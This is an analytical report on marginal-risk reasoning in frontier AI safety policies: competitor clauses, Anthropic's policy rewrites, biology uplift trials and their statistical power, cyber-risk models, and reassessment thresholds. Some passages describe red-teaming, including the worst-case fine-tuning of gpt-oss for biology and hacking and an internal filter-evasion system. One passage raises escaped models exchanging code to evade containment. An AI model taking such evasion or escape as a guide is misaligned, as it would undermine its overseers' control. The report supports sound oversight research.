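The argument for these clauses is that if a dangerous model is already available, extra protection on a similar one achieves little. Williams and colleagues divide this argument into three claims that a company would have to establish before lowering its safeguards: that the other model has crossed a capability threshold, that its safeguards are weaker, and that matching them would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

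Companies struggle to determine whether even their own models have reached a capability threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections while still unsure whether the model had reached the threshold that required them. A company judging a rival's model has less evidence. It may rely on the rival's published test results, which may come from different methods or exaggerate performance. If it overestimates the rival's model, it could lower its own safeguards in response to a danger that does not exist.

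Safeguards are even harder to compare from outside. Companies keep some secret, and testers cannot detect every safeguard from a model's behavior. Two developers may also achieve the same protection with different techniques. Williams and colleagues add that companies appear to lack rigorous methods for measuring how well their own safeguards work. Commercial pressure could push every uncertain judgment in the same direction. Even without that pressure, a company with an independent 80% chance of being right about each of the three claims would be right about all three only 51% of the time.

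Whether total risk would stay level depends on the kind of risk. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues identify three conditions, on the assumption that the two models are equally capable:

- Awareness: people with bad intentions know about the competitor's risky model.
- Low switching costs: they can move to it with little trouble.
- No complementarity: using both models together gives them no additional help.

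A hypothetical example shows how much awareness and switching matter. Suppose 1,000 people a year seek dangerous help from AI. Of these, 300 know about the rival's model and use it, and it blocks half of them. The other 700 use a more famous model, which blocks 99% of them, so 150 + 7 = 157 people get help. If the famous model's developer relaxes its safeguards to block only 60%, the number rises to 150 + 280 = 430, even though the model still blocks a larger share than the rival's and the two are equally capable.

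If all 1,000 already used the rival's model, 500 would get help whatever the famous developer did, and the competitor argument would be correct. The argument is therefore strongest when the rival has already done most of the damage. Williams and colleagues question whether criminals know about the rival's model and could easily switch to it. They doubt more strongly that the models don't complement each other, because one may be good at planning and another at solving practical problems, and a criminal could use both.

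The argument fails more clearly for accidents. Harms from ordinary use, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice or worsening a user's delusions, rise with the number of users. If a badly protected model seriously harms one user in 100,000 each year, a rival with 50 million users harms 500 people a year. If a company with 200 million users weakens its safeguards to match the rival's, it harms another 2,000 people a year who would have been unharmed using its safer product.

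Loss of control over AI systems also fails the test. Williams and colleagues point out that a second badly protected model could double a 1% risk, and that several escaped models might exchange code or strategies and become harder to contain. The second model would add less risk if both were likely to fail for the same reason, but a company would need evidence of this before relying on it.

Williams and colleagues find the closest parallel to the competitor argument in research on dangerous viruses. If several laboratories already work with a virus, people may consider the added risk from one more fairly low. But those laboratories, unlike AI companies, operate under strict supervision. It is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor has had more fatal crashes.

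A company could also face legal trouble. If a worker was employed in turn at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two would have caused the same cancer, each mine owner could truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable. An AI company that had once recognised a danger and installed protection against it would find it especially hard to claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

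### The lone pause and Anthropic's rewrite

The developers' main reply is that holding back could make the world less safe. Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that if one developer paused to install safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the same reasoning as the previous section's claim of negative marginal risk, because if a safer developer's arrival lowers the total risk, its departure raises it again.

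The reply depends on the paused company being safer than those that overtake it, and on others continuing at full speed. It also supports continuing to train models better than it supports weakening safeguards. A company that stops training models may quickly fall behind, while one that keeps an expensive filter against requests for weapons falls behind more slowly, if at all. GovAI objected mostly to dropping protections of this kind. A developer could therefore consistently refuse to pause alone and also refuse to copy a rival's weaker filters.

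Anthropic's policy has moved gradually towards this argument. The first version, published in September 2023, allowed the company to loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the exception. If another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because its contribution to the risk would be small. It promised that it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards to keep risks "below acceptable levels".

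Anthropic rewrote the policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropping the implied promise to pause and separating what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Some more demanding measures, including security strong enough to stop governments from stealing model weights, became industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

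Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain how the baseline for future safeguards changed. Anthropic previously started from a high level and could come down if competitors did not match it. It now starts from a lower level and goes up if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two arrangements would give the same result if every company knew exactly what the others were doing. GovAI's analysis of the competitor argument shows that they don't, so the starting point is likely to decide the outcome, and uncertainty about rivals is now a reason to stay with the weaker safeguards instead of keeping the stronger ones.

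Anthropic added commitments for certain situations. If it has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models are well protected, it will match their protections or wait. Anthropic promises no delay in the likely intermediate situation, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in cases its commitments do not cover. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

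Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite but became more positive. They think the collective problem is real and that an honest policy is better than a promise the company would probably break. The old exception also gave Anthropic a motive to argue that its marginal risk was small even if it was not. But they say an actual pause would have credibly signaled that the danger was serious, and they do not expect a written admission of high risk to have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They add that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

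### Risk Reports and the remaining 2023 baseline

In return for dropping the promise, Anthropic introduced Risk Reports, which it will publish every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's publicly deployed models and internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. For each threat, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, give an overall assessment, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk.

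Marginal analysis has a limited place in these reports. If Anthropic finds that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, and defends its own decision to proceed partly by pointing to other developers, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the marginal argument plays a major part in a decision, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, as well as from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

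Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. Readers should therefore see both the absolute and the marginal risk, which answers much of Alaga and Chen's complaint. But Anthropic does not have to stop if the absolute risk is high. It also writes the report itself, although outside reviewers must examine the report if it covers highly capable models and the public version omits important information.

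The policy still uses a fixed baseline in its threshold for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic asks whether a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote defines "otherwise" as, for example, a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. Competitors' releases don't change this baseline, so a series of small improvements would eventually add up to cross the threshold. However, the baseline only determines when Anthropic recognises the danger. The safeguards that follow depend on the split between company plans and industry-wide recommendations, and so partly on what other developers do.

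Anthropic has revised the policy several times since February. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). Later that month it gave the Trust the power to request outside review of a Risk Report, and in May it revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, requires Anthropic to disclose, at a high level, when it has removed material from the public version of a report.

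Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) followed in August. Its chapter on misaligned models rests on claims about the level of risk, for example that expected harm from known misalignment is low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined another chapter, on AI systems that speed up AI research, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed in November that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

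Since August, Anthropic appears to have changed its plans and its assessment of its own position more than the policy itself. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic removed one safety goal on 19 October because it had met the goal early. The goal was to have an internal system that could find ways around its filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes an amended share-offering document of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated research, a test of how fast AI is progressing. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, and did not think its newest released model had reached the threshold.

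Zinner's newsletter article was written with the help of a bot, but it quotes the filing directly and still treats version 3.4 as the policy in force. If Anthropic concludes that a particular model has crossed the same threshold, its conditional commitments about competitors will apply for the first time to one of its own highly capable models. It would then have to judge whether it is ahead of its competitors, level with careful ones or level with careless ones. In November, Anthropic was still evaluating the implications.

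### The release of gpt-oss

OpenAI used several baselines at once when it published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It could not withdraw the models or monitor their use after release, so it had to consider how others might modify them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers took the role of an attacker and trained the larger model further to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they used tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they used competition-style puzzles in which the model has to break into a system.

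The retrained gpt-oss performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its High threshold in both areas. The team also compared the retrained model with open models that anyone could already download, including DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, all from Chinese developers. On most of the biology tests, existing open models in their ordinary form came close to the retrained gpt-oss. The team concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open models but would not substantially advance them.

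The comparison with o3 connected gpt-oss to a fixed threshold, because if o3 was below High and the retrained gpt-oss was weaker than o3, gpt-oss was below High too. OpenAI therefore did not need its competitor clause, which concerns safeguards for models that have crossed the threshold. The comparison with open models used a moving baseline and addressed NTIA's question about what a new release adds to weights that are already public.

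The method was sensibly biased towards caution. OpenAI's researchers retrained their own model to be dangerous and compared it with rivals in their normal state. Had they retrained the rivals in the same way, the gap would probably have been smaller, so the measured difference is more likely to overstate than understate what gpt-oss added in biology. However, the tests measured how well models answer questions and complete exercises, and a small difference in scores does not show how many more people could make a weapon.

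Scores also do not measure who can run a model. The larger gpt-oss model can run on a single powerful graphics processor and the smaller one on a good laptop, whereas Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters and needs far more hardware. For someone who could not run Kimi K2, the relevant baseline was a weaker open model or none. This problem of switching costs applies whether a developer is lowering safeguards or publishing weights. An attacker may also find better ways to retrain gpt-oss than OpenAI tried in 2025.

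The results also don't measure the combined effect of all open models, since the baseline already included DeepSeek R1 and the others. It now includes gpt-oss too, so the next developer can compare a slightly stronger open model with gpt-oss and reach the same conclusion, and so can the one after that. Of OpenAI's comparisons, only the one with the High threshold would eventually stop such a series, and only as long as OpenAI leaves the threshold unchanged.

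## Detecting a small increase in experiments

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss compared models with one another. To find out how much a model helps people, researchers run an uplift trial, a design borrowed from medicine. They recruit people who resemble the users they worry about, such as beginners in biology, and randomly divide them into two groups. One group works with an AI model and the internet, the other with the internet alone. Talent and motivation should then be similar in both groups, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model. The researchers choose a measure of success in advance and compare the two success rates. If 10 out of 100 people succeed with the internet alone and 14 out of 100 with the model as well, the uplift is 4 percentage points, or a factor of 1.4.

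Chance alone often produces a gap of that size. Statisticians measure this with a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the model had no effect. For 14 against 10, the p-value is about 0.26. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05.

Early trials found no statistically significant effect. In a study published in 2024, the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, had small teams plan biological attacks on paper, some with chatbots and some without. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) note in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that the study had only fifteen teams, used models from the summer of 2023, and had a p-value of 0.64. With fifteen teams, only a very large gain could have been significant. OpenAI's 2024 study had 100 participants and also found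 no significant effect.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

By early 2025, models were outscoring specialists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), but nobody knew whether a beginner could turn such answers into successful laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with the non-profit Active Site in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and gave 77 of them access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. Each group had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

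The participants attempted five tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and they had to work out which materials they needed. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The team's preregistered main measure was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no AI (6.6%). But the AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant.

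Because so few people finished the core tasks, the team also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, which runs from a moderate handicap to more than a doubling. They put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. The team chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the registered comparison. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but this is much weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would be, because someone who gets stuck at an early step misses all the later ones.

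### What 76 people in each group can reveal

Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At those rates, about 75 people in each group would have given the trial a 90% chance of a significant result. This chance, called the trial's power, depends on the true size of the effect and the number of people. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, describe a survey of 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The forecasts came to 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group.

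With a true rate of 6.6% in the internet group, the same trial could detect only a very large gain. If five people finish in the internet group, at least thirteen must finish in the AI group for the team's one-sided test to give a p-value below 0.05. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true rate with AI would have to be about 22%, more than three times the baseline. Hong and colleagues' own calculation is slightly more favourable, with 36% power if the true rate with AI was about 12% and 73% if it was about 17%. On those figures, power would reach 80% at a true rate near 19%.

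A gain of 1.4 times would raise the rate from 6.6% to 9.2%, and a trial of this size would have only about one chance in ten of detecting it. Suppose that each of five successive models raises the success rate 1.4 times over the one before:

6.6% → 9.2% → 12.9% → 18.1% → 25.4% → 35.5%

The total gain is 1.4^5, or about 5.4 times. Suppose also that the developers run a trial of this size for every release, with the previous model as the baseline. The trials become more sensitive as the rates rise, and the last has about a one-in-three chance of detecting its gain. There is still about a one-in-three chance that none of the five detects a significant difference. A single trial comparing the fifth model with the original tools would detect the difference more than 99% of the time. Successive small gains therefore become easier to detect against a fixed baseline, because each trial measures the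 accumulated gain rather than only the latest one.

This series is an illustration, because Hong and colleagues compared access to models with no access, and nobody has measured a 1.4-fold gain from one model to the next. Some upgrades may add nothing, and success rates cannot exceed 100%.

### Showing that an effect is small

"No significant difference" means that the data are compatible with no effect. To say that a model is safe, a developer needs data that are incompatible with an effect above some stated limit. Researchers can show this by choosing the limit in advance, calculating an interval for the uplift, and checking that the whole interval lies below the limit. The two-sided version, called an equivalence test, rules out large effects in both directions, but only the upper limit matters for misuse.

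On Hong and colleagues' main measure, the ratio between the groups was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This interval excludes a threefold uplift but not a twofold one. Their estimate for a typical task has the same upper end, from which they conclude that mid-2025 models probably gave an uplift of no more than about 2.6 times. A base rate of 6.6% could still rise to 17% within that limit.

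The table shows roughly how many people a trial needs if 6.6% succeed without AI, for 80% power and a one-sided 5% test.

| Aim of the trial | People in each group |
|---|---|
| Detect a true gain of 3.3 times | 76 |
| Detect a true gain of 2 times | 280 |
| Detect a true gain of 1.4 times | 1,400 |
| Show that the gain is below 2 times, if there is none | 360 |
| Show that the gain is below 1.4 times, if there is none | 1,500 |

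The last two rows assume that the model does not help at all. If the true gain is 1.2 times, showing that it is below 1.4 would take about 6,700 people in each group, because the two values are so close. Harder tasks require even larger groups, since people who fail in both groups provide little information about the model's effect. A small trial is more informative if researchers choose a task that more people complete, such as growing cells, but they then learn less about the difficult steps that may be what stops an attacker.

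The two kinds of test also give developers opposite incentives. If a model passes whenever a trial finds no significant uplift, the easiest way to pass is to run a small trial badly. If it passes only when researchers have ruled out a stated uplift, a small trial is inconclusive, which gives the developer a reason to pay for a larger one. Someone still has to choose how much uplift to rule out, and Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much uplift for beginners is meaningful.

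The academic standard for claiming an effect may become stricter. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. This would reduce false discoveries, but with 76 people in each group it would raise the smallest reliably detectable rate from about 22% to nearly 30%. A regulator who treated every non-significant result as reassuring would then miss more real gains. The guidelines also ask researchers to report the size of an effect with its interval instead of a yes or no, which largely avoids the problem as long as decision-makers read the upper end of the interval.

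Researchers could also get enough participants by pooling several trials. Four trials like Hong and colleagues' would roughly halve the interval on a logarithmic scale, so an estimate of 1.42 would have a range of about 1.0 to 1.9 instead of 0.74 to 2.62. But the trials would need similar participants, tasks and models, and models change quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the eight weeks of Hong and colleagues' trial, and the participants began using them. By the time four teams had finished, few people would still be using the models they had tested. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a paper on a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes the cost and slowness of such experiments as a hard limit on their role in continuing risk assessment. It recommends using the experiments to learn how people and AI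 systems work together and where they fail.

### Larger gains on written tasks

Trials that ask for written answers have found much larger effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 beginners eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Answers written with mid-2025 models were 4.16 times as accurate as those written with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets that experts had also attempted, beginners with AI outscored experts who had only the internet.

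This interval excludes 1 by a wide margin even though the study had fewer people than Hong and colleagues' trial, partly because the effect was larger and partly because participants answered many questions. Ten of them, none with a science background, worked through the shorter questions for two months, alternately with and without AI. Because there were only ten people, the result may not hold for a wider population. The models alone often did better than the beginners using them, which suggests that more practised users would gain more.

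Anthropic reported gains of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4 in its 2025 trials on plans for acquiring biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues say the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stronger safeguards on Opus 4, but they consider earlier trials of this kind, which had perhaps eight to ten participants, extremely small.

Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, asked people with a little scientific training to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. The researchers confirmed a material uplift (one both statistically significant and large enough to matter) only for radiological weapons. Some participants planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Comparing a person's two plans removes differences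 in ability between people, but nobody revised a plan on the second day without the model, so part of any improvement may have come from the extra day's work.

The 2025 laboratory result is a poor guide to current models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models in the trial's chat records often gave incorrect advice, and that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. Beginners may still be unable to carry out better advice. The gap between 4.16 times on paper and 1.42 times in the laboratory could mean that hands-on skill is the main obstacle, in which case better models will not help much. Participants in both of Hong and colleagues' groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. No one has published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

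### When the comparison group has AI too

Ordinary search engines now often answer questions with a paragraph written by AI. If the comparison group sees these answers, the trial compares people who have a lot of help from AI with people who have a little. Suppose 5% of people succeed without any AI and 10% succeed with a chatbot, so the chatbot doubles the success rate. If search results give 40% of the comparison group as much help as the chatbot would, 7% of that group succeeds, and the chatbot group's success rate is 1.4 times as high. The trial would then need about three times as many people to detect the difference.

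Participants may also cheat. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, notes that members of a comparison group can use a commercial chatbot at home, whereas patients in a drug trial usually cannot buy the new drug. A bonus for good results gives participants a reason to cheat.

Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots and AI summaries on the devices and the network, and had participants do their research only in supervised sessions. In the exit survey, four of the 76 people in the internet group said they had occasionally used AI, and excluding them did not change any conclusion. Zhang and colleagues told their comparison group to use a search tab without AI summaries. They could not rule out that people used other chatbots, but most people doing the written tasks were paid by the hour and had little reason to cheat.

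Blocking AI in the comparison group gets harder as AI spreads, because a firewall can hide a search engine's summary but not a web page that someone wrote with a chatbot. Blocking also makes the comparison more artificial. People who are used to chatbots may have become worse at searching without them, in which case taking AI away would exaggerate the uplift. Researchers using a fixed baseline must still keep AI out as well as they can, while those using a moving baseline should let the comparison group use everyday AI tools. Results from trials with different baselines cannot simply be pooled.

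### Estimating the increase without a trial

Nobody can run a trial in which half of a country's intelligence service hacks a foreign government with AI and the other half without it. For such cases, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* proposes calculating the added risk from its components. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four factors:

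expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Most of the figures used for the no-AI baselines come from the two or three years before criminals widely adopted AI, and one specialist reviewed each baseline.

To estimate AI's effect, experts look at a task from a standard hacking test and judge how each factor would change if attackers had a model able to solve it. They give a best guess, a highest and lowest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. After discussing their answers, they estimate again. A computer then draws thousands of combinations of values from their ranges to produce a spread of possible damage.

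Because the factors multiply, small changes in each can produce a large change in expected damage. If AI raises each of the four by 20%, expected damage roughly doubles (1.2^4 is 2.07). Errors multiply too, so if each estimate could be off by a factor of two and the errors are independent, the total could typically be off by a factor of about four. If the experts err by a factor of two in the same direction on all four, the total is off by a factor of sixteen.

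The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine agreed to take part, and they estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used estimates from an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different experts. The simulated experts also estimated the ransomware scenario, and they mostly agreed with the humans about probabilities. But for quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts sometimes gave figures up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimate of the total increase could be more than ten times as large as theirs. One human expert estimated a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

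With the best AI of October 2025, seven of the nine scenarios showed more damage than the baseline. State espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies showed less. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues also found a technical reason for the drop. Some baseline ranges included a small chance of very high damage. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges that left it out, which lowered the average even when their best guess hardly changed.

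The models also leave out improvements in defence and assume that attackers can get around an AI company's safeguards, both of which could overstate the added risk. But they may also miss rare disasters and entirely new kinds of attack. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and present them as a way to find where experts disagree.

Later researchers can at least check a numerical forecast. If it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and reported losses stay flat, its designers have to explain why. But the baseline is uncertain even for cyberattacks, because victims often conceal attacks and failed attempts rarely become public. For biological weapons, the record consists mostly of years without an attack. That record limits how high the baseline can be, but researchers can learn little from it about whether a new AI model has raised the risk 1.4-fold.

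## Capability growth through many small releases

Gains too small to detect in a trial with human participants can still add up to a large change in what models can do. The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many standard tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 set a record of 150.0 in August 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. Most of the record-breaking releases over those thirteen months raised the score by less than 1.5 points, but the total rise was 17 points. That is about 70% of the gap between GPT-4, which scored 125.8 in March 2023, and GPT-5.

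The total rise is more reliable than the individual steps. Epoch revises the index from time to time, and the last scores in the series come from later editions than the first. OpenAI's o1 model, for example, has 142.3 points in one edition and 142.7 in a later one. That 0.4-point revision is more than a quarter of a 1.5-point step but a small fraction of a 17-point rise. The index measures general ability, so it does not show how much a release adds to any particular risk; a model could gain all its points in mathematics without improving at biology.

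Suppose the 17 points come from twelve equal gains of about 1.4 points, one per release, and a company fully tests any model at least 5 points ahead of the one it is compared with. If the company compares each model with the previous release, it never runs a full test. If it compares each model with the last one it fully tested, it fully tests the fourth, eighth and twelfth.

### Counting from the last full assessment

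Until February 2026, Anthropic counted from the last full assessment. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), staff first ran quick tests to decide whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment. Either of two changes was enough:

- The model's effective compute was at least four times as high. This means it performed as well as if Anthropic had trained the earlier model with four times the computation.
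- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements made after the main training had accumulated.

If neither applied, Anthropic considered no further testing necessary, although the officer responsible for the policy could still order it.

If three successive releases each have 1.7 times the effective compute of the one before, none reaches a factor of four by itself. Relative to the last fully assessed model, however, they have 1.7, 2.9 and 4.9 times the effective compute, so the third needs a comprehensive assessment. If Anthropic compared each release only with the previous one, such releases would never require the assessment, even after ten of them had multiplied effective compute by about 200.

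The rule had a gap because Anthropic tracked the two kinds of progress separately. In the same policy, it informally estimated that improvements after training were equivalent to multiplying effective compute by about 3 a year, or 1.7 in six months. A model with 3.9 times the effective compute and almost six months of such improvements would have met neither condition, despite a combined gain of about 6.7 times. Anthropic used calendar time for the second condition because it had no better way to measure those improvements. It had originally allowed only three months, but found this pushed teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods.

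Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had a similar rule in its first version, published in May 2024. The company aimed to evaluate its models every time effective compute rose sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning. To leave a safety buffer, it also planned warning tests that would flag a model before it came within a factor of six, or three months of fine-tuning, of a dangerous capability level. If that level lay at 100 units of effective compute, the warning would have to come before about 17 units. A model that gave no warning at 16 would be tested again by 96, before it reached the dangerous level. *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, a critique of the first version, objected that the testing schedule was an aim and not a commitment.

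How often these rules required tests depended on the pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the compute used for leading models grew 4.2 times a year, and that better algorithms multiplied effective compute by another 2.8 times a year. Together, these increase effective compute about 12 times a year. At that rate, it grows fourfold in about seven months, close to Anthropic's six-month limit. Sixfold growth takes almost nine months, so Google DeepMind's three-month limit would normally have come first.

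### What replaced the multiples

Neither company still uses its multiple. Anthropic dropped the fourfold rule when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the rule now appears only in the list of past changes in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic replaced it with Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Between reports, Anthropic promises to publish an extra analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has analysed.

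A system card, the document a company publishes with a new model to describe its tests, can count as a public analysis. If every small release has a system card covering the relevant risks, each release becomes the baseline for the next, and there may never be one that is significantly ahead of its predecessor. The accumulated change is then not assessed until the next Risk Report, at most six months later.

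A calendar limit allows larger gains between tests as progress speeds up. Including improvements made after training, Anthropic estimated gains of about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, or roughly sixfold in six months. If progress were twice as fast, six months would allow a 35-fold gain. A fourfold limit would instead require the company to test twice as often.

Google DeepMind replaced its numbers with a judgment about when to reassess a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes version 3.0 of the company's Frontier Safety Framework, under which the company assesses a new frontier model before its first external release and assesses later versions if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The quoted passage does not specify whether the increase is measured from the previous version or from the last one assessed.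 Google DeepMind reassesses because a change may undermine the argument that the model's risks are acceptable, so it makes more sense to measure from the model that the argument was about. Someone who compared each version only with its predecessor could still overlook a series of small changes. Google DeepMind restructured the framework's risk management section in April 2026. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the revision an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

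Other companies in METR's comparison kept parts of the old approach. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. Microsoft checks its leading models at least every six months to catch improvements made after training. OpenAI applies its framework to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks its existing safeguards do not address. Splitting an improvement into ten updates does not avoid this rule, because the tenth update is as close to the threshold as a single large one would be. But staff have to judge what is plausible before running the full tests.

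### Repeat assessments in the EU

The European Union combines calendar limits with a test of the overall level. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", a category that depends partly on training compute. A developer that signs must run light tests, which may be automated, throughout a model's life. It chooses when to run them, for instance after a certain amount of time or computation, and must justify its choice.

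The developer must complete a full assessment before it puts the model on the market. According to METR, it must repeat the process if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. It must also repeat the process for its most capable models on the market, updating its report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months. It does not have to redo parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

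In the full assessment, the developer must define measurable levels of risk for each of the main dangers, including at least one level that the model has not reached. It must show, with a safety margin, that each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, and estimate when it expects to have a model above the highest level already reached. A company therefore fails the assessment if it reaches an unacceptable level of risk, whether in twenty small steps or one large one.

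### Models similar to a safe one

Under the EU Code of Practice, a developer can do less work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a company that trains Anthropic's large, medium and small models, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, together. If the company shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little left to do for them. It need not appoint outside evaluators for the similar models or give independent researchers free access to monitor them after release. *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that it need not publish summaries of these models' reports.

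The exemption is for one danger at a time, so a model may count as similar for hacking but not for biological weapons. The developer must meet three conditions:

1. It does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant quick benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
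3. It knows of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to expect an increase.

The second condition could let risk build up if developers were free to compare each model only with the one before it. Suppose a company treats a 3% higher score as minor and compares model B with model A, then C with B, and so on. If each model scored 3% higher than the last, the tenth model after A would score 34% higher than A, although the company had never found more than a minor difference. If it had to compare every model with A, it would have to justify a 6% gap by model C.

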